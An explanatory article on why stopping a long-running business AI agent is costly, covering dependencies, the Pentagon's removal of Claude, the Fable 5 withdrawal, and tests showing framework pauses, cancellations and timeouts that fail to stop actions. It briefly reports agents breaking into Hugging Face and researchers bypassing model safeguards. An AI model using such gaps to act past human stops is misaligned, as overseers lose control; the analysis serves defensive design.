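# Why shutting down an embedded AI worker becomes costly, and how rollback is designed

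## What an embedded AI worker is and what stopping one involves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as searching files, sending emails, changing records or moving money, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Agents are now common in large companies. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* reports that the consultancy KPMG put adoption at 53% in the second quarter of 2026, based on a survey of more than 200 senior leaders at US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

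An *embedded AI worker* is an agent that stays in place for months, has standing duties, lasting memory and its own access to business systems, and does work that other work depends on. Stopping an agent that does only one job is about as disruptive as closing a spreadsheet, but stopping an embedded one interrupts a service, perhaps with several dozen pieces of work unfinished. The manager who gives the order may not know what else will break.

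### The parts of an agent

The model, usually a large language model, only takes in text and produces text. The legal scholar Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model asked to send an email only produces a request. Another program with access to the email account executes that request and sends the email.

This other program is the *harness*. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes it as the loop that calls the model and routes the model's requests to the right systems. The harness also stores the agent's records. Perez argues that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures will halt it whatever the model produces. An operator can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection.

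*Tools* are functions that the harness can call for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. A model also needs *memory* because long tasks overflow its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Harnesses therefore save summaries, write notes to files that the model can consult weeks later, and keep a log of events.

*Credentials* are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent use other systems. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists the types that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre means, including API keys (codes that identify a program to an online service), OAuth grants (permissions to act in someone's account without the password) and sessions that are already logged in. A company may keep all of these away from the model. In Anthropic's design, they sit in a vault, and a separate proxy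 fetches the right one for each call.

An agent's *state* is everything it needs in order to continue: memory, task records, files, plans, and the condition of the systems it works on. Where that state is stored makes a large difference when the agent is stopped. Anthropic at first put the log, the harness and the agent's working files into one container, a sealed software environment on a server, so when a container failed, the whole session was lost. Engineers call a machine like this a pet, because it needs individual care and can't easily be replaced, and they call interchangeable machines cattle. Anthropic fixed the problem by moving the log out of the container, so that a new harness could read it and continue from the last event. This solves only the technical half of the problem, because a business can still come to depend on an agent so much that it can't do without it, wherever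 the state is stored.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has used an AI agent to pay its suppliers for 14 months. The agent handles 400 invoices a day. It matches each one to an order, checks the amount, writes to the supplier if something is wrong, and submits the payment. About 60 invoices are open at any moment. The agent holds nine credentials, including those for the bank, the accounting system and a shared mailbox. It also keeps a memory file of supplier exceptions, which no employee has read in full. The exceptions include a supplier that bills in two currencies and another that sends a harmless duplicate invoice every quarter.

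This agent has all the features that make an agent embedded. It has standing duties, since invoices arrive whether or not anybody assigns them. Its memory has built up over roughly 118,000 invoices, assuming 21 working days a month. It has its own access rather than borrowing a clerk's. Other people also rely on its output, so a buyer who promises a supplier payment by Friday is relying on the agent, even if the buyer has never heard of it.

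The invented example is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, includes a cautionary scenario about a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. The scenario illustrates a break-in, since an attacker who captures the agent also gains its access, but the same access and reliance would also make the agent hard to switch off. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a company that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent handle supplier payments.

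### Kinds of stop

A *stop* is any act that ends or interrupts an agent's work. The popular term "kill switch" covers several such acts, which differ in what they end and what they leave running.

The mildest way to stop an agent is a *pause*. An operator suspends a task or a queue, and the agent's memory and access stay as they were. The finance manager in the example might hold all payments to one supplier while the other invoices go through. A pause can also be automatic, as with what the trade publication TechTarget calls a circuit breaker, which halts part of an agent's activity when spending or the rate of calls passes a limit. TechTarget also calls a pause a "session quarantine", but a *quarantine* in the stricter sense goes further. It cuts a suspect agent off from some or all systems while keeping its state for examination. The payments agent would lose access to the bank and the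 mailbox, and investigators would still have the memory file and the task records as the agent left them.

*Termination* ends the agent's program. Perez notes that shutting down the server it runs on may achieve little if somebody or something can restart the program elsewhere. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the National Cyber Security Centre advised that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" at once. According to Turner, the centre warns that, besides ending the agent's own process, operators may have to restrict network access and interrupt the link between the agent and the servers that run its model.

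The business that uses the agent controls all of these steps, but it usually does not control *withdrawing the model*. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. Such a withdrawal leaves a customer with the harness, the memory and all nine credentials in place, but no model to use them. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the workflows built on a model "could be disrupted overnight". The June withdrawal was a mild case, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few businesses had probably built much on it. Losing a model that had run a company's payments for a year would be more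 disruptive.

A customer also can't always switch to a different model and carry on, because harnesses contain assumptions about the model they were built around. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, and added resets to the harness to correct for this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets were useless. That mismatch was harmless, but a business that switches models in a hurry could run into a harmful one.

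The widest kind of stop is *removal*, in which an organisation takes a supplier's AI out of all its systems, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Removing even one agent takes planning. In IT Brew, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix advises firms to audit the agent's last 60 days of activity, work out who its absence will affect, and then deactivate it without deleting it, so that they can restore it quickly if the plan proves wrong.

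When a vendor builds an agent into business software, it may also be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this question but leaves it open. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server under the harness, the servers under the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms typically control these places, and a halt at one may leave work running at another.

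### Why a stop is not a rollback

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo those it has already taken. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping. In ordinary office work, it includes sent messages, placed orders, completed payments and altered records. Each is an *external effect*, meaning a change outside the agent's own records.

*Rollback* returns the agent and the systems it changed to an earlier acceptable condition, partly by restoring saved state and partly by compensating for changes that can't be undone. If the payments agent has paid a supplier twice, someone has to ask for a refund, because switching the agent off does not bring the money back. Stopping and rollback can also happen separately, since a company can reverse one bad payment while the agent keeps working, or stop an agent and find nothing that needs reversing.

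Stopping an agent is awkward when it has started an action but not finished it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes a hypothetical agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to halt. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists more things that can continue after an agent is stopped: work it delegated to another agent, actions it scheduled for later and programs it launched. Stopping the agent can even trigger new activity, because a program may be set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The operator must disable that task before stopping anything. Lu is writing about test environments, where operators can keep a protected record of everything an agent starts, but a business that has let an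 agent run for 14 months may have no such record.

### What a stop costs

The *cost of stopping* an agent is the lost work, missed service and necessary repairs that result, whether or not the agent was at fault.

Work lost is the agent's unrecoverable work on unfinished tasks. In the example, the work lost on the 60 open invoices includes a half-finished price check and a supplier's explanation that the agent had read but not yet written down.

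Service missed is the work the agent would have done during the outage. It grows every hour and soon exceeds what people can handle. If a clerk needs ten minutes per invoice, one day's 400 invoices take about 67 hours, which is a full day's work for more than eight clerks. The company probably moved those clerks to other jobs a year ago.

Repair is the work of getting back to normal. Staff must establish where each open invoice stands, restore or replace the access they cut, and fix whatever the interruption broke. Recovering the double payment is a cost of the agent's error, not of repair, because the company would face it even if it never stopped the agent. Managers who count it as repair will overestimate the cost of stopping.

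The harm from stopping also depends on how abrupt the stop is. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, usually without harm, with a chemical plant, where a sudden stop can release the heat and pressure that the running process contains. Operators must shut a plant down in a set order. An embedded AI worker is more like the escalator at first and becomes more like the plant as it takes on duties. Lu therefore advises that any service that must continue be handed to a trusted replacement before the agent stops, which is sound advice if a replacement exists.

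Two standard measures from disaster recovery, the practice of restoring computer systems after a disruption, also apply to stopping an AI worker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both in its contingency planning guide for federal systems. The *recovery time objective* is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effect on the work it supports becomes unacceptable. The *recovery point objective* is the point before the disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, which determines how much recent work it can accept losing. In NIST's illustration, a hypothetical organisation can tolerate 72 hours without invoice processing and sets recovery times of 12 to 36 hours for the computer components that support it.

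For the payments agent, a recovery time objective of one working day means accepting a backlog of up to 400 invoices. A recovery point objective of one hour means accepting the loss of an hour's records, which is about 50 invoices if the working day is eight hours. These objectives limit missed service and lost work, but they don't cover repair.

Recovery time and recovery point both need some care when the system is an agent under suspicion. An organisation wants the same system back after a flood, but if it restores the same agent within an hour of an unexplained payment, it may restore the fault too. Recovery time should therefore be measured until invoices are being paid again, by whatever means, rather than until the agent is running. The recovery point covers only data. Restoring an hour-old copy of the agent's records does not reverse the payments made during that hour, so the records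 would list as unpaid some invoices that the bank has already paid.

How much disruption a stop causes matters for safety because early evidence against an agent is nearly always weak, such as one odd payment or a log entry that nobody can explain. Perez cites a study of agents that slid into violations through small, reasonable-looking steps, in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. Such a warning is useful only to someone prepared to act on it, and a manager who expects a stop to leave suppliers unpaid for two days will want something closer to proof. If the stop takes only twenty minutes, the manager can act on a hunch, investigate, and switch the agent back on if nothing is wrong. Making a stop less disruptive removes one good reason to wait, but it does not guarantee that anyone will act. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders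 walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

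## How state and undocumented dependencies build up

The supplier-payments agent would have been easy to remove on its first day, when the clerks still knew the job and nobody else used the agent's records. Fourteen months later, stopping it would leave suppliers unpaid and break things that no one can list in advance. The company came to depend on the agent through ordinary decisions, most of which saved time or money, without anyone deciding to make it indispensable.

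### Knowledge that only the agent holds

The agent's memory file of supplier exceptions starts empty. Suppose in the third week the agent queries an invoice because the amount doesn't match the order, and a clerk replies that this supplier bills in two currencies. The agent saves a note and doesn't ask again. The clerk doesn't record the answer anywhere else, because the agent now does the job. At three notes a week, the file holds about 180 after 14 months, and some of the clerks who supplied the answers have left the company.

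If one invoice in 50 involves one of these exceptions, a replacement without the file will mishandle about eight of the 400 invoices each day. Some errors surface quickly, because a supplier paid in the wrong currency will phone. But the replacement may also pay the quarterly duplicate invoice, and the company may not notice until the year-end audit. Missing knowledge therefore mostly raises the cost of repair, until staff have rediscovered the exceptions one by one.

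Keeping a copy of the file is only a limited help. The agent wrote the notes for its own use, so one may contain only an instruction to treat a supplier "like the one in March". If the company stopped the agent because it suspected a fault, somebody also has to check that the notes are right before another system acts on them.

### Users that nobody has recorded

The agent also keeps a table of expected payment dates in a shared folder. A treasury analyst links the company's cash forecast to it. A buyer checks it before promising a supplier payment by Friday. Someone in the warehouse writes a short script that uses it to hold back new orders to suppliers with disputed invoices. They don't need permission to use the table, so they don't tell the finance manager.

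Undocumented dependencies were a problem before AI agents. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), which drew on experience with predictive machine-learning systems at Google, used the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that silently take a model's output as their own input. The predictions end up in a file or log, and an engineer with a deadline uses them because they are the most convenient signal available. After that, a change to the model, even an improvement, can break a system that the model's owners don't know about.

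Undeclared consumers are hard to find because they depend on data. Software tools can trace which programs call a piece of code, but, as Sculley and colleagues point out, tools that trace who uses a piece of data are far less common. The payments company could probably find the warehouse script by searching its own code, but not the buyer. An access log would show that the buyer opens the table every morning, but not what the buyer then promises, or to whom.

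The damage can also come long after the dependency began. In an example from the same paper, a firm changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new ones in a prediction system to ease the transition. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies them, and the system breaks, even though it could have worked without the old numbers from the start.

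The paper draws on engineers' experience and doesn't measure how common undeclared consumers are. It is also about models that mostly produce scores. The problem is probably worse with agents, because an agent sends emails, edits records and files documents, all at particular times of day, so other people have more to pick up and use.

Software engineers have a rule called *Hyrum's law*, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a system has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the developers promised in its documentation. Wright noticed this when even very simple changes he made to widely used code caused failures in distant systems.

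Observable behaviour includes timing, wording and mistakes. If the payments agent submits its payments at 11 each morning, the treasury team will learn to move cash into the account by 10:30. If its table always lists payment dates one day early, the analyst will add a day in the forecast, and a replacement that lists the right dates will make the forecast wrong. A supplier may filter its email by the agent's usual subject line. None of this is in the agent's specification, so a replacement could meet the specification in full and still cause problems for the treasury team, the analyst and the supplier.

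Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't define how many users are "enough", and an agent with 40 users will have many behaviours that nobody relies on. But a manager who wants to stop the agent can't tell which behaviours those are. Asking users won't settle this, because people who have adapted to a system's timing generally don't know that they have. Some organisations find out what people rely on by switching a system off for a short, planned period.

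For the payments company, undeclared consumers raise the cost of missed service, because the outage affects the cash forecast and the warehouse as well as the suppliers. They also raise the cost of repair, because staff have to find each break before they can fix it. And because these consumers are undeclared, a manager deciding whether to stop the agent has to guess the total cost.

### Work shaped around one system

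While other departments adapt to the agent's output, the finance team builds workarounds for its mistakes. If the agent sometimes mistakes credit notes for invoices, for example, someone adds a paragraph to its instructions and a filter to catch any it still misclassifies. Over 14 months, the team makes dozens of these corrections, each tailored to one model's behavior, as Anthropic's resets were for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

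Sculley and colleagues warned that *glue code*, the supporting code that moves data into and out of a general-purpose software package, tends to tie a system to that package's peculiarities until even testing an alternative takes too much work. They roughly estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. Someone who replaces the model therefore changes only a small part of the system but has to test the rest again. They recommend putting a standard interface around the package so that less of the surrounding code depends on its details.

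Even a newer version of the same model can cause this problem. According to the cloud company CloudPe, moving to Claude Fable 5.1 breaks existing pipelines, partly because developers can no longer force the model to use a particular tool. Its reasoning records are also tied to the model, so a fallback model can't read them. Tuning a system to a particular model raises the cost of repair. It also lengthens the outage, because engineers need time to rework and test the system.

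Meanwhile, the clerks stop paying invoices. In the second month they check every payment, in the sixth they check a sample, and in the ninth the company moves them to other jobs and closes their user accounts at the bank, which is good security practice. Their skills fade as well. Each of these changes raises the cost of missed service. Eight clerks with working bank accounts could pay a day's invoices by hand, but without them the company will pay only the most urgent.

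Approvals are the last dependency to form around the agent. Suppose the auditors reviewed a specific agent, running on a specific model, with a limit of $50,000 per payment, and the bank accepted its credentials on that basis. If the agent were shut down, engineers might have a replacement running by the afternoon and then wait six weeks for the auditors to approve it. Approval requirements set a minimum length for the gap in service, however fast the engineers work, which raises the cost of missed service. They also give the company a reason to keep the approved system even when a better one is available.

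These processes reinforce one another. After the clerks move on, new exceptions go only into the memory file, and a buyer with a question can ask only the agent. None of the resulting cost appears in a budget. Sculley and colleagues treat such deferred costs as *technical debt*, a term the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the long-term costs of developing software quickly. They add that some debt is worth taking on. A company might reasonably accept a difficult exit to free eight clerks' time, provided it has estimated how difficult the exit will be.

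### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense has had to remove an AI system that much of its work had come to depend on. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said the company would keep providing its services for "no more than six months" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The order came from a dispute over usage limits, not from anything Claude had done. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic had asked for two exceptions in its contract, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

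By then, the government had been using Claude for about two years. In March, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, where Claude mainly sifted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports.

Much of the difficulty of removing Claude from the Pentagon's software lay in what others had built around it. Maven Smart System, made by the defence-software company Palantir, gives the military intelligence analysis and helps it select targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude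 and rebuild parts of its software. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said swapping models was simple. The magazine concluded that rewiring everything around the model would be the hardest part.

Users had also learned which prompts worked badly and which outputs needed checking. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried in Scientific American that staff might trust a new model too readily at first, because they would still be looking for Claude's mistakes, and its replacement would make different ones.

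Undocumented dependencies slowed even the first step, finding where Claude was in use. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. More than four months after Hegseth's order, the Air Force Research Laboratory was still compiling an inventory. On July 9, it asked its contractors to find and report every use by August 1 and remove them all by September 1, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, quotes a government contracts lawyer who doubted that most vendors could certify their whole supply chain as free of Anthropic, because their software might include open-source code from the company.

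In March, an official told Military Times that staff were using tools like Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets. Developers complained that they would lose agents they had built to sift through data. In the same report, Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

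The deadline moved twice while this work went on. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have been August 27. On March 6, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which set the deadline at September 2. On April 2, Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which is less than a page long, until May 21.

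On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, predicted that the move would be complete by the end of the month. He said that about 90% of it was done, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the transition had "been great" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and 39 days after the original deadline.

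Michael's forecast was nearly right about the date, but the description of a smooth exit is harder to accept. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that, the week before its statement, the department was still using Claude for intelligence work and in military operations against Iran. Both accounts may be true if the last 10% included important work. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had a reason to play down the difficulty, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included contractors.

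Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months doesn't quite match what happened either. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements on May 1 with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks. It finished removing Claude about five months later. The estimate may have been too pessimistic for most systems, or the department may have shortened its approvals. Some teams may also have given up Claude before they had a certified replacement, in which case the cost of stopping continued after October 5.

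#### Why 220 days is not a measure of difficulty

Several things besides technical dependence slowed the removal of Claude. The US and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and analysts were using Claude to support the operations. Few commanders would choose to change tools at that point. Davies's memo also allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative.

Many users preferred Claude. One contractor told Military Times that it was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, according to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. Workers who put off giving up a favourite tool delay its removal, even if replacing it would take only an afternoon.

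Others did not expect the order to last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, hoping for a settlement. Contractors were weighing whether to switch quickly or withdraw in a way that would let them return. The courts gave them some reason to wait. MeriTalk reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic on August 27 in its challenge to the broader federal restrictions, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on September 25. Ten days after the second ruling, the department announced that it had finished.

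The long deadline probably slowed the removal, since an organisation with six months to do something seldom finishes in two. A determined department in peacetime might have needed far fewer than 220 days.

In March, Kahn described Claude at the Pentagon as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, with no connection to anything that could act in the outside world. Removing the payments agent, which holds bank credentials and has 60 open invoices, would take further work that the Pentagon mostly avoided.

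Still, all the mechanisms in the payments example appear in this case. The Pentagon dealt with them largely by taking its time and keeping Claude running while it prepared replacements, which limited the loss of service. That was acceptable because nobody suspected Claude of doing harm. If a department suspected its main intelligence tool of doing harm, it would face the same rebuilding and approvals, but every extra day of use would carry a risk.

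### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much more abrupt. Anthropic had released both on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

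This order did come from a suspicion about the model. The government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also trained an additional safeguard, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 from June 26, and that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services 19 days after the order and was due to return to the large cloud platforms later.

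Reports of the business effects are mostly general. The founder of the Indian security company Indusface told NDTV that the withdrawal was "an operational shock", but gave no figures for lost work or revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers and a letter in which more than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. The most concrete loss in that report is that companies had to cut short their security experiments with Mythos.

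Neehar Pathare, head of the Indian security company 63SATS Cybertech, said in Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that without the models Indian firms had to return to older testing tools and manual code review, so fixing a vulnerability would again take weeks instead of hours. But Pathare also said that banks and fintech companies were still designing their automated testing around the models. For them, the withdrawal delayed an improvement rather than interrupting a service customers already relied on.

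Most users of Fable 5 could switch to another model immediately. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, and many customers presumably still had the prompts and workflows they had used with older models four days earlier. Software can also make switching easier. When the reseller LLM Gateway suspended Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter, requests for the model returned a clear error, the system stopped selecting it automatically, and customers whose software named Fable 5 had to choose another model.

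Even three days were enough for some dependencies to go unnoticed. A legal guide in the National Law Review warned that companies whose software automatically adopts the latest AI model could have been running on Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it. The guide suggested checking model names, aliases (labels that point to whichever version is current), routing rules and fallback settings. It also advised companies to find out whether their validation procedures or promises to customers required a review before switching models.

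### Time in service and substitutes

Claude's removal from the Pentagon was slow and laborious, while most businesses seem to have got through June without lasting damage. This difference could mean that dependence builds up over time, but it could also mean that time hardly matters and substitutes matter a great deal. Fable 5's users had another model within minutes, whereas the Pentagon in March had no other approved model on its classified networks. The cases also differ because the military had six months' notice and strict certification rules, while most of Anthropic's customers had no notice but could switch models without outside approval.

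The security teams that lost Mythos 5 had used it only briefly, but they had no equally capable replacement, and theirs was among the clearest losses in June. So stopping a system can do harm after only a few days of use if there is no good substitute, although these teams mainly lost an opportunity to test. The Pentagon's agreements with seven other suppliers did not make the removal quick, because somebody still had to rebuild the workflows and a deadline five months away gave people little reason to hurry.

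Separating the two influences would take records of many shutdowns, including those of long-serving agents with a tested replacement and new agents without one. The influences are also connected, because a substitute becomes less suitable when nobody uses it. In June, a company could return to Opus 4.8 because its old prompts were only days out of date. After a year of adjusting everything to Fable 5, it would still have had access to Opus 4.8, but its old prompts would no longer have matched how the company worked.

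## What happens to unfinished tasks when an agent is stopped

When the finance manager stops the payments agent, about 60 invoices are open. Each is an *in-flight task*, one that the agent has begun but not finished. For some, the agent has only read the invoice, while for others the money may already have left the account without appearing in the agent's records.

### One invoice at four stages

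Suppose an agent has matched an $18,200 invoice from a packaging supplier to an order and checked the amount, and the model has just produced a request to pay it. The payment is still only *proposed*. If the agent is stopped now, no money moves, and the company loses a few minutes of checking.

Next, the harness *accepts* the request. It confirms that the payment is below the $50,000 limit and adds it to a queue for the program that deals with the bank. After that, stopping the model doesn't stop the payment, because the bank program processes the queue whether or not the model is running. This is one reason switching an agent off isn't enough to withdraw its authority.

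The payment is *executing* once the bank program has opened a connection and started sending the instruction. A stop may cut the connection just before or just after the bank accepts the instruction, and the manager can't choose which.

The most awkward stage is *committed but unconfirmed*. The bank has accepted the instruction, but its reply hasn't reached the harness, so the company's records still list the invoice as unpaid, and someone has to ask the bank whether the payment went through. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that a sender whose connection breaks midway can't tell whether the operation succeeded or whether it is safe to try again.

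*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines an action's *commit point* as the point past which the tool can't revoke the action on its own. An email reaches its commit point when the tool hands it off for delivery. In Britain and the EU, a customer generally can't revoke a payment order once the bank has received it. A stop can prevent an action only before its commit point, and afterwards the company has to reverse the action or accept it.

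Some actions have several commit points. A card payment may need an authorisation, which reserves the money, and then a capture, which collects it. Stopping the agent between the two leaves the money reserved.

### Four ways an action gets past a stop

Most companies build their harness on a *framework*, a ready-made library that supplies the loop, the connections to tools, and controls such as approval requests, cancellation and time limits. Khan identified four ways in which a run can still act after it has been paused, cancelled or timed out, although a manager who uses these controls will assume that it can't.

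An agent may carry out other actions while one waits for approval. Frameworks save time by running independent branches of a job in parallel, and an approval request may pause only its own branch. Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve a $48,000 payment and, in the same step, emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The email goes out before the framework hands control to anyone who could decide, so a quicker decision wouldn't stop it. If the manager rejects the payment, the supplier will already have a written promise of it.

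An action may also take effect after someone has cancelled the run. Whether it does often depends on how the programmer wrote the tool. An *asynchronous* function hands back control whenever it has to wait, for instance for a reply from the bank, and in Python the framework can cancel it at those moments. Other tools block until they finish, so the framework runs them on a separate *worker thread*. It can stop waiting for the thread and report the run as cancelled, but it may have no way to end the thread, so a payment can still go through. A developer answering a question in the AWS forum thread *activity workflow threw activitytasktimedout but process is still running* explained that Java provides no method to end the thread.

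Time limits can fail for the same reason. When the limit passes, the framework stops waiting and reports a failure, but the thread keeps running. In *startToCloseTimeout not terminating execution of activity*, Shawn_Jones, a user of the workflow software Temporal, described a scheduled job that kept running after Temporal had recorded it as failed. The next scheduled run then started alongside it. With payments, a false report of failure is dangerous because the natural response is to send the payment again.

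Finally, an action may happen twice when the run resumes. Some frameworks save the agent's progress only between steps, so they restart an interrupted step from its beginning. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, warns developers that any code before a pause in the same step will run again. If one step pays a supplier and then asks the manager to approve a change to the supplier's record, the manager's approval can trigger a second payment. LangChain recommends placing such actions after the pause or in a separate step. It also advises re-reading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, because they may have changed.

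### How six frameworks performed

Khan, an independent researcher, tested six open-source frameworks for these failures. The main tests used no AI model, because the controls belong to the framework and work the same way whichever model is running. Each test was the smallest workflow that could show one failure. A simple function replaced the tool and added a line to a log when a real tool would have passed its commit point. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test had a yes-or-no result. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

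| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a reported timeout | Repeats an action on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | On worker threads only | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | On worker threads only | Yes | No |
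| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | On worker threads only | No | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Yes, on worker threads | No, but reports the timeout late | Not tested |

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action let a parallel action run during the pause. CrewAI takes human input only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause to test. Its time limit fails to stop late actions because the error appears only after they have gone through.

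The other columns show that some of these failures are avoidable. Three frameworks keep the results of completed work, so they don't repeat it. OpenAI's doesn't let developers set its time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but prevents a false report. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set in the surrounding program.

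Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to check whether the approval failure was specific to hand-made examples. Each had three to eight steps, one approval request and one to three actions. All 577 actions that were parallel to the approval request and scheduled in the same round ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in a later round ran during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. So a developer who puts the approval directly before a payment on the same branch does protect that payment, but parallel actions in the same round as the approval request can still run before anyone approves.

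#### Live models and ordinary tasks

This failure occurs only if a sensitive action is requested alongside the approval request, which can happen when a model requests several tool calls at once. Khan tested four live models on three tasks that had tended to produce this pattern, with 300 runs per model. The sensitive action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

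The action went ahead every time a model produced the pattern. Khan acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the test workflow put the approval request and the sensitive action on separate branches. The figure of 215 therefore mainly measures how often these models bundle their calls on tasks chosen to encourage it. A company can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would do so.

The results were more reassuring on ordinary tasks. Khan also recorded GPT-4o and Claude working through the retail and airline episodes of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. In the earlier tasks, batches had mixed sensitive actions with harmless lookups, but none of the 71 batches containing a sensitive action did so here. GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions together in nine of its 52 batches, while Claude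 never did.

The task seems to matter as much as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of job, each with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and emailing a confirmation is a similar job, so the payments agent could well request both at once too. But GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do this more or less often.

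Some of these failures have also occurred outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 relevant incidents in the issue trackers of three frameworks, including work that restarted from the beginning and cancelled jobs that ran to completion. None involved a person discovering that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding whether to approve something. This may happen rarely, or people may not notice when it does.

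The comparison of several systems' controls in *Airlock* (2026) suggests that unreliable stops are common in agent software. A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to one another, has no command for cancelling every task, and its documentation describes cancelling a single task as an attempt, with no guarantee of success. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, cancels asynchronous tools but lets other tools and the current message finish.

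Even a developer looking for these problems can miss some. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) listed 30 requirements for a harness and checked Crewroom, a harness Joshi had built, against them. Crewroom did not fully meet 14 of them, including the requirement that a stop apply everywhere and prevent any new tool call or model request from starting.

### Durable execution

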